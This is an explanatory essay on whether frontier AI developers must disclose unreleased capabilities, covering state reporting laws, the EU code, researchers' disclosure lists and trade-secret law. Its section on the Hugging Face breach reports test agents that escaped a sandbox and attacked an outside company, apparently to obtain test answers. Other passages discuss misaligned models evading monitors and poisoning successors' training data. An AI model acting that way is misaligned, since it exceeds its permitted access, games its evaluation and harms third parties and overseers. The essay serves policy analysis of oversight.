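# Trade secrets, security and race signaling as objections to disclosing unreleased AI capabilities

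## What are unreleased AI capabilities, and why is their disclosure disputed?

An unreleased AI capability is something an AI model can do that its developer has measured or used but not offered to the public. Most of these capabilities are in models held by frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies often work with their newest models for months before releasing them to customers, and a growing part of that work is building more models. California and New York have passed laws that require some reporting on this internal work, and researchers have asked for much more. Developers worry that such reports could reveal proprietary methods, help spies or spur competitors on.

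### From training to release

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that encode nothing when training starts. During pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of data. The resulting model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, people and automated graders score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer also teaches the model at this stage to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon.

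Meanwhile, staff score the model on benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, and probe it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies going through safety tests, evaluations and refinement. The commentary reasonably counts this as a good thing.

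Staff put AI models to work before testing ends. OpenAI's researchers used their coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", after a 24-hour window in which staff stress-tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Both examples come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a list of things for developers to report.

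The model that employees use can also differ from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request because researchers find an unrestricted model more useful. An internal model may read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and its developer may keep training it from week to week because no customer needs a stable version. Charnock and colleagues point out that running a model with far more computing power can also raise its abilities. A model can therefore be publicly available while some of its capabilities remain unreleased.

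Some models never go on sale. The most obvious motive is competitive, since a developer that sells a model that speeds up research gives its rivals the same help. AI Frontiers expects this motive to strengthen as models get better at technical work, and gives the example of Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. A developer may also judge a model too dangerous to offer widely, or may hold one back for a time, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. But training is expensive and an unsold model earns nothing directly, so keeping one private makes commercial sense only if the developer expects a lot from using it internally.

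### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers do not agree on a term for unreleased AI capabilities. A 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. This definition depends on who has access, so a system that even one outside customer can use does not count.

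Charnock and colleagues reject that test. They call a model internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core systems. Whether the public can also use the model makes no difference, because a release does not end its internal use. For example, if a company starts selling a model that writes its training code, the model is no longer internally deployed under the access test, even though it still does that work with the same permissions and the same chance of doing harm.

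They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use. They grant that these models carry a danger of their own, because outsiders have little idea what the models can do and therefore what a thief would gain by stealing one.

The broader usage of "internal deployment" suits the dispute over disclosure better. In this sense, the term means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it also sells the model. Internal deployment and unreleased capability overlap, but either can occur without the other. A developer that measures a hacking skill in a new model, then neither uses nor releases the model, has an unreleased capability but no internal deployment. If a developer's engineers write code with the same product that customers rent, that is internal deployment without an unreleased capability.

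### Why AI research is the case that matters most

If a company withholds a model that writes unusually good advertising copy, it gains some sales and the public loses little. Withholding a model that does AI research has higher stakes because the model helps build the next one. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use shapes everything the public later sees, because choices that no outsider can examine determine which systems will exist and when. If the research model is good enough to speed up work on its successor, and the company withholds the successor too, the gap between the company's capabilities and those available to the public can widen with each round.

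Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used in research could distort safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. A fault in a training pipeline may not show up until the next generation and may be hard to trace, whereas a chatbot's faults show up in its conversations with customers.

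Outsiders learn how much of AI research has been automated mainly from the companies doing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that he expects the whole process to run without people, a view he calls reluctant, and that he is "not sure society is ready". Clark has a commercial interest in this prediction, but also better access to the evidence than most people. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automated research could speed up progress dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers fail to notice, especially early on. This possibility matters even to someone who doubts Clark's prediction.

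### The resilience approach, and what it needs to see

Some people think society can be safe without knowing what goes on inside an AI developer. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as electricity did, while institutions adapt.

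They distinguish four stages that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce equally sudden effects. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Progress is even slower where errors can do serious harm. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, and such failures make buyers and regulators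 cautious.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They therefore want governments to focus on how people use AI and to rely on resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Examples include stronger computer security, screening of orders for dangerous biological material, and early warning systems. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans, because the knowledge is already widespread and because a defence that relies on a single chokepoint fails completely once that chokepoint is breached.

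The argument depends on visibility, though visibility is not among its stated premises. In its own examples, people outside the company could see the technology at work and had time to respond. Automated trading probably played a part in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which everyone saw, and regulators brought in new curbs on trading. Self-driving cars improved over two decades on public roads, where a regulator could revoke the licence of a company with a poor record, as happened to Cruise.

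Kwon and Casper list the signals that a released product produces whether or not its maker wants them: its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn about an unreleased capability only when the developer chooses to disclose it.

Several of the speed limits also weaken. The company that invents the method also builds the tool and adopts it, so there is no sceptical buyer or procurement process. Some friction remains, since engineers have to change their habits and models still make mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with the self-driving car, which had to learn where mistakes injure people. AI research probably falls somewhere between the two. A machine can test code in seconds, but a full-scale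 training run takes weeks and costs a lot of money.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not replied to this difficulty directly, but their 2025 essay bears on it. They accept that AI doing AI research might bring unbounded speedups in methods, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They add that faster methods would still have to pass through the slow stages of innovation and diffusion. These points address the speed of change, but outsiders cannot adapt to even a gradual change if it is hidden from them, and a stolen or misbehaving model can do damage without any diffusion.

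They concede much of this last point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026. They write that attackers don't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, so safety from misuse depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from a given capability. They also say the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available is "at most a few months". If that also held for models that developers have not released to anyone, there would be less to disclose. But their evidence is the spread of models that anyone can download and of paid access to developers' systems, which is weak evidence about models that developers use only internally. To check the figure, outsiders would need the information whose disclosure is in dispute.

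The closest thing to a reply is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025 that sets out what the two camps agree on. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. An AI-generated abstract of the article, which is weak evidence for its exact wording, lists transparency from developers, independent audits, a government able to track the technology, and the prevention of unmonitored recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems).

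Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful", and their resilience measures include early warning systems, adverse event reports and whistleblower protection. So people who favor resilience have no reason to oppose disclosure as such, and they have one strong reason to want it. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for example, could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything like it, but defenders can use that time only if someone tells them it has begun.

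### Who might learn of a capability, and what developers fear

A company's disclosures can reach four parties, and much of the dispute depends on which of them people have in mind.

The public is the widest audience, and includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, who can criticise a developer's claims and prepare for new capabilities. A government can do more with the same facts, since it can investigate, legislate and warn the operators of power grids or hospitals. Charnock and colleagues name California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office as natural recipients of detailed reports that the public would not see. Outside examiners work under contract and usually promise confidentiality. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's internal material on these terms, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it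 access to their most capable internal models.

No developer means to inform its rivals, but they can read any public disclosure and may also get information meant for an official or an examiner through a careless employee, a break-in or a public-records request. Kwon and Casper regard companies' worry about such leaks as legitimate. Foreign intelligence services can use the same routes.

Developers object to disclosure for three reasons. An account of which tasks a company gives its models, and when during training, could give competitors methods whose value depends on secrecy. Details of what an internal model can do, and how the company guards it, could show spies and hackers what is worth stealing and where security is weak. News that one developer has a strong internal model, or has shifted computing power towards automated research, could push others to work faster and less carefully.

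## What must developers report today, and what would the reports reveal?

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report to officials on models they use internally. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must also report to the EU's AI Office. A developer could meet most of these duties without saying much about what its unreleased models can do. Researchers have drawn up much longer lists of the information they want.

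### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties concerning internal use apply only to large developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

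SB 53 centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that doubles the speed of AI research poses no catastrophic risk under this definition unless someone can connect it to one of those outcomes.

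A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that an internal model gets around oversight. A company can describe these procedures without mentioning any particular unreleased model. Kwon and Casper point out that nobody has defined "extensively".

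SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company does not trigger this report.

The main reporting duty for internal models is confidential. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

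That duty requires little detail. SB 53 does not say which tests a developer must run, whether the summary must name a model, or whether it must include any scores. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives no underlying evaluation data and cannot independently check what it is told. They add that the law does not specify which changes to an internal model require an update before the next summary is due. A developer that sincerely judged its internal models to be safe could probably satisfy the duty with a one-page summary. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

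Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

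In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that added reporting and registration duties to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to handle them, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Large developers will have to send the new office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The wording of this duty is almost identical to California's. Kwon and Casper, who studied the version Hochul signed in December 2025, found that it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also found that registration would help the state identify which companies the law covers, but would not reveal which internal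 systems those companies have.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further in a few places. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists its effective date as 1 January 2027. Large developers will send the same kind of internal-use summary to the state's emergency management agency. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot wait until they have finished investigating.

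From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and must renew it every year or whenever there is a material change. The statement identifies the company, its offices and, if it is closely held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. From 2028, the company must also hire an independent auditor each year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, and the company must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. The audit covers the section of the law that requires the internal-use summaries, so the auditor will at least be able to confirm that the company prepared and sent them.

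### Europe and Washington

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Two of its provisions bear on unreleased capabilities. Measure 7.1, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the American laws requires developers to report so directly on the automation of AI research. Measure 9.3 gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

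Measure 7.1 is weak because of its timing. Kwon and Casper explain that a developer must submit the detailed report when it places a model on the market. For a system used only internally, the AI Office's main document is the company's general safety framework. If a company uses a model to write training code for six months and then launches it, the AI Office should learn about that use. If the company keeps the model for its own engineers, the office may never get a detailed report. The AI Act itself reaches somewhat further, since it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and the duty to report incidents applies throughout a model's life.

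The United States has no federal equivalent. According to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026, developers have no broad legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has laws on breaches of personal data, but these rules do not cover an AI model that learns to deceive its developer during testing.

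In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a stronger reporting rule, but never made it final. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report to the department every quarter, including on the results of safety testing and on how they protected model weights. The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

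Members of Congress tried again in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also describes twice-yearly audits of large developers. The draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the firm thinks this could include the California, New York and Illinois laws. It mentions no federal counterpart to the quarterly internal-use summaries. If Congress passed the draft in that form, officials might get better audits but lose the only regular report on models that nobody outside the company can see.

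### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

A real attack involving an unreleased model in July 2026 made it much easier to see where these laws fall short. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability.

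For the test, researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers.

OpenAI's announcement was voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary first published by Lawfare, that the company may have had no legal duty to report the breach. They discuss the three state laws together because all three define a critical safety incident in the same words, although only California's was in force that July.

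Most of that definition depends on harm to people. The theft or alteration of weights, or a loss of control, counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

The one remaining possibility is that a model deceives its developer. Such an incident is reportable only if the model did so to get around controls or monitoring, it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find room for doubt about each condition.

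They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to finish its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public account did not cover whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exemption for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI much, because its researchers wanted to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The authors think the hardest condition to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model increases risk a little, and this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

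I don't think the last point is as favourable to OpenAI as the commentary suggests.

Legislators wrote the condition in terms of risk, and two of the three routes to catastrophe they listed, an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control, happened here on a small scale. An official could reasonably argue that agents that have done both have demonstrated increased risk, while a company lawyer could just as reasonably answer that nothing about the breach suggested a risk of 50 deaths. The company has to choose between these readings before officials do, within days and with incomplete evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, when the purpose of reporting is to get such information to officials.

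OpenAI might still have reported the breach to California in a quarterly summary, but only if it had assessed the catastrophic risk involved and had counted a safety test as "internal use", a term that SB 53 leaves undefined. Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in duties of this kind, because a company that has to report only the assessments it makes, with no legal minimum, has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which limits how far they can cut back on assessments, but they write the frameworks themselves.

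The definition of a critical safety incident has another gap, which matters even more for unreleased models. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best internal model and used them quietly, the theft would not count as such an incident until someone died or was injured. Operators of power grids and hospitals would want to know long before then.

Even a mandatory report could have been very short. A developer could fill in every required field of California's form without answering any of the questions outside experts asked about the breach. They wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether the models were helpful-only versions, how OpenAI noticed the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Several of these questions came from Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study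 of internal deployment gaps. OpenAI's voluntary summary did not answer many of them either.

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They accept that this would produce more reports, and suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem. The extra reporting seems reasonable, since the form takes minutes to complete. It would be harder to justify if the details included everything the outside experts asked for, because a full account of how agents escaped a sandbox is also useful to anyone who wants to repeat the escape.

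### What researchers would add

Charnock and colleagues wrote their four-category list partly to specify what legislators left undefined. They intend it for the public documents that accompany new models and for the private reports that developers must submit under the state laws and the EU code.

Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, and in which areas, such as hacking, the internal models are well ahead. It would give scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench, which METR uses to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering. It would also state how much of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to those that do privileged work.

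The usage category covers the kinds of task the models do and how long they typically work without human steering, from seconds to days. It also covers what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the review is done. Under safety mitigations, the developer would describe its monitoring and controls, say whether it has tried to get a model to fool the monitors, and report scores on tests for misalignment. Governance covers who has access, which uses the company prohibits (such as a model modifying its own weights), which worrying behaviours it watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them.

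Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies will not welcome all of this, so they pick out four items that they believe offer "significant benefit whilst presenting minimal burden and risks":

1. the concerning behaviours that the developer monitors, and its planned responses;
2. broadly, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
3. the safety mitigations in place for internal models;
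4. the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and the methods of review.

They mainly argue that developers already do much of this or have promised to. Signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to covering internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and OpenAI has described publicly how it monitors its coding agents. They propose a new report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if nothing changes sooner.

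This is a sensible list for getting companies to agree, but it asks little about capability. Only one of the four items concerns what the models can do, and it begins with "broadly". The list leaves out benchmark scores, computing and hours of unsupervised work. The claim of minimal risk also needs qualifying, because Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that details of monitors and classifiers could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, to evade them. They would share such details only with regulators and trusted examiners. Although a general account of safety mitigations is fairly harmless, a precise one could be among the most dangerous disclosures on the list. They did not estimate what the reporting would cost, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

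In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how fast AI research is being automated. Some track how much of the research AI systems do, and others track how fast AI is improving. The rest concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper also rates how sensitive each metric would be for a company to share, which makes the list useful in this dispute.

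| Sensitivity | Metrics | Main reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI scores on research tasks; staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies gladly publish good results, and survey answers are subjective |
| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; misalignment tests; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time | Weak results could embarrass a company or show where it stands, and fine detail could expose its priorities |
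| Moderate | Computing's share of research spending | It reveals the structure of spending but no techniques |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research; number and performance of researchers; lists of what AI systems may do without approval | They could expose poor oversight, security weaknesses, research strategy or salaries |
| High | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions; how computing is divided among activities | They reveal internal decision-making, resources and research productivity |

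Not all of these reasons concern secrets. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI systems' attempts to subvert research as sensitive partly because the public might lose confidence in the company's products. A developer has reason to avoid that, but its customers and regulators have as much reason to want to know about the attempts. Other figures are less secret than they seem. Anyone can estimate the number of researchers at a company from LinkedIn, and outsiders have already used companies' spending to estimate how they divide their computing.

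For confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry, Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics: AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of computing, and computing's share of research spending. The last is the simplest to calculate:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, mostly salaries. Computing's share of spending is 80%. If AI agents take over half of the other work, and the company spends $5 billion on computing and $500 million on the rest, the share rises to 91%. But if the company keeps all its staff and spends $9 billion on computing for a bigger training run, the share is 90% with no additional automation. An official would also need to know how the company divides its computing among different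 uses to tell the two cases apart, because automation should shift computing towards running models internally. That breakdown is one of the two figures companies would least like to share.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. Research could also be almost fully automated but still held up by one human task, such as choosing its direction. Once AI takes over that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely change. And since companies would collect most of the data themselves, they could understate automation to avoid government intervention.

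### What each kind of fact gives away

The harm a disclosure could do depends largely on how much detail it gives. A company that uses an unreleased model to write training code could tell officials only that the model does this work. It could also report the extent of the capability, such as that the model writes, say, 60% of the changes and works for nine hours at a stretch without supervision. Or it could explain how it achieved the capability, including which parts of the pipeline the model works on, with what data and tools, and how the company trained it to be so good.

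A company can describe its safeguards at the same three levels of detail. It can disclose that it monitors its internal models, how often the monitors catch a misbehaving model, or how the monitors work.

Current duties mostly require only the shallowest level of disclosure. A developer can complete an incident report, and probably a quarterly summary, by saying little more than that something exists or has happened. The description of use under Measure 7.1 could be similarly general. The research lists go further, mainly by adding measures of size: benchmark scores, hours without supervision, proportions of code reviewed and the division of computing. Neither list includes training methods. The closest items are details of monitors, permissions and the particular pipelines in which models work, and Charnock and colleagues would share the most sensitive of these only with trusted third parties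 and regulators. Auditors in Illinois could also see methods, since they are allowed to see whatever their work reasonably requires.

Disclosing even shallow facts can do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that a description of how a company uses its models could alert competitors to a new use, and a competitor that knows an idea works can invest in it with less fear of wasting money. News that a company had shifted computing power towards automated research could also push rivals to move faster, even if they learned no technique from it.

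The table separates three kinds of reader who might see a leaked or published report. A competitor wants to copy the work, a spy wants to steal the model or the knowledge behind it, and a racing rival wants to know how fast it needs to go. The competitor and the racing rival may well be the same company.

| What the disclosure covers | Examples | What a competitor would learn | What a spy would learn | What a racing rival would learn |
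|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | A brief quarterly risk summary; the date and short statement in an incident report; a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones; a general list of tasks | That the goal is achievable, and perhaps a use it had not considered, but no method | Which company has a model worth stealing, and whether it claims to monitor that model | That another developer may be ahead in this area, but not by how much |
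| How large it is | Benchmark scores; hours of work without supervision; proportion of pipeline changes that people review; number of subversion attempts; division of computing | How its own models compare, and where the other company is investing | Which model is most valuable, and how thinly people supervise it | The size of the lead and how fast it is growing, which gives the clearest reason to speed up |
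| How the company achieved it | Training data and methods; the exact place of a model in the pipeline; tools and instructions; the workings of monitors | A method it could copy without paying to discover it | Knowledge it could use without stealing the weights, and ways around the monitors | A way to catch up, and a reason to expect that others with the same information will do so too |

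## When can a developer withhold information as a trade secret?

A developer could claim almost any fact in that table as a trade secret, including the fact that a capability exists. American law defines trade secrets broadly, and the state reporting laws let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. But the protection has limits, which courts have only begun to define for AI companies.

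### The legal test

Under both California's trade-secret statute and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because others don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. No agency registers or examines trade secrets in advance. A company treats the information as secret, and a court decides whether it qualifies only if a dispute reaches it.

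Trade secret protection is narrower than patent protection. The law forbids acquiring a secret by theft, bribery or breach of confidence, but a rival that works out the same method independently may use it. A developer may therefore have reason to hide even the existence of a capability, because a rival that learns it is possible can legally look for its own way to achieve it.

Much of the information inside an AI company could meet this test. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas, business strategies and "knowledge of what does not work". Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, adds that even the fact that a capability exists, or that a company is pursuing it, could qualify if the company guards that fact and would lose a competitive edge by revealing it.

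Suppose a developer finds that its internal model can run a week of machine learning experiments without help, and tells only employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. Two competitors had considered the same project but dropped it because they doubted it would work. Disclosing the result would not reveal a technique, but it would remove their doubt and save them the cost of finding out. The developer would then have a respectable claim that the capability's existence is a trade secret.

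A company can't claim the existence of a capability as a trade secret once it has publicized it. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was holding back a model with gold-medal results in mathematics, the model's capability stopped being secret, although the method remained secret. Companies often want investors and recruits to know how good their unreleased models are, but they can't tell them and also claim that information as a secret.

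General facts are also harder to defend as trade secrets than specific ones. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a recipe or manufacturing instructions are easy to defend because anyone who has them can copy the product. An abstract description reveals less, so its owner has more trouble proving that keeping it secret has value.

### What developers may redact

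SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Martinez (2025) notes that this permission covers only published documents, so it doesn't extend to the confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. Martinez sees this as a risk for developers, who often build and test models with information licensed from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. Since the law prescribes so little about the summaries, a developer can usually avoid the problem by leaving the secret out. It doesn't have to mark the omission as long as the summary isn't misleading, whereas a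 redaction in a public document shows readers that something is missing.

Hattingh's 2025 article covered draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, but his main criticism still applies to California's final text, SB 53. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and the law provides no procedure for an official to review them. The Attorney General could presumably sue over a redaction that hid no real secret, but would first have to suspect that the redaction was unjustified.

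Illinois's auditors will have access to the unredacted text, which could discourage the most careless trade secret claims. When this was still a proposal, Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a questionable claim. When he returned to the subject in January 2026, New York's act also exempted trade secrets, though its reporting duties were revised later that year.

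Hattingh worries about two kinds of redaction. The first is legitimate but leaves the public unable to understand the risk. For example, a developer might remove the whole description of an efficient safety test it invented because a competitor could reproduce the test from its basic premise. The second is doubtful, because the company has an argument for secrecy but wants to avoid publishing for some other reason. If no one tests that argument, the company alone decides what to withhold.

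### Two proposed repairs, and the case against them

His first proposed fix is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact information for security, and a legislature could explicitly protect specific things, such as model weights.

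The second is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. Before rejecting a claim, the attorney general would hear from the developer and let it suggest another way of informing the public. The developer would then publish the revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already require companies to justify their trade secret claims in this way, and the chemical rules also let members of the public ask for a review.

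Both repairs have problems. "Reasonably informed" is vague, and a secret published by mistake can't be made secret again. Hattingh answers that the developer would decide first and would need to publish a secret only if it could find no safer way to inform readers. That reassures developers, but it also means the exception would do little unless someone could challenge their decisions.

A contest procedure also has drawbacks. An attorney general's office would need people who understand frontier models, and it would hold a collection of the passages that companies most want to hide.

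Both repairs also apply only to redactions, not to omissions. Hattingh counts it in the proposal's favour that developers would remain largely free to choose what to include in their safety documents and how to phrase it. A company that expected to lose an argument over redacting a paragraph could therefore replace the paragraph with something bland. To prevent this, a legislature would have to specify what information the documents must contain, which is a bigger change than either repair.

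Hattingh considers the exception more important than the contest procedure, because developers would learn early that secrecy claims won't always succeed. The contest procedure looks easier to defend, since an official can read a secret privately without destroying it. An exception that forces publication destroys the secret, which raises a constitutional question.

### When publication becomes a taking

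The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth applies that rule to the states. The argument against forced publication is that a trade secret is property whose value depends on others not having it, so a state that compels publication destroys the property and must compensate the owner.

The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but did not accept that the government must pay whenever it publishes one. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) sets out the facts. Pesticide companies had to register their products with the federal government, which meant submitting formulas and data on health, safety and the environment. The law on what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could do with this information changed twice,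 and the Court treated each period separately:

- Before 1972, the law did not mention disclosure. Monsanto had received no promise of secrecy and could not reasonably count on it, especially in an industry of such public concern.
- From 1972 to 1978, a company could mark its submission as a trade secret, and the EPA then had to keep it confidential. Publishing that data could be a taking, because the government had given its word.
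- After 1978, the EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data even if it was a trade secret. Monsanto knew this when it submitted new data in return for permission to sell, so publication took nothing from it.
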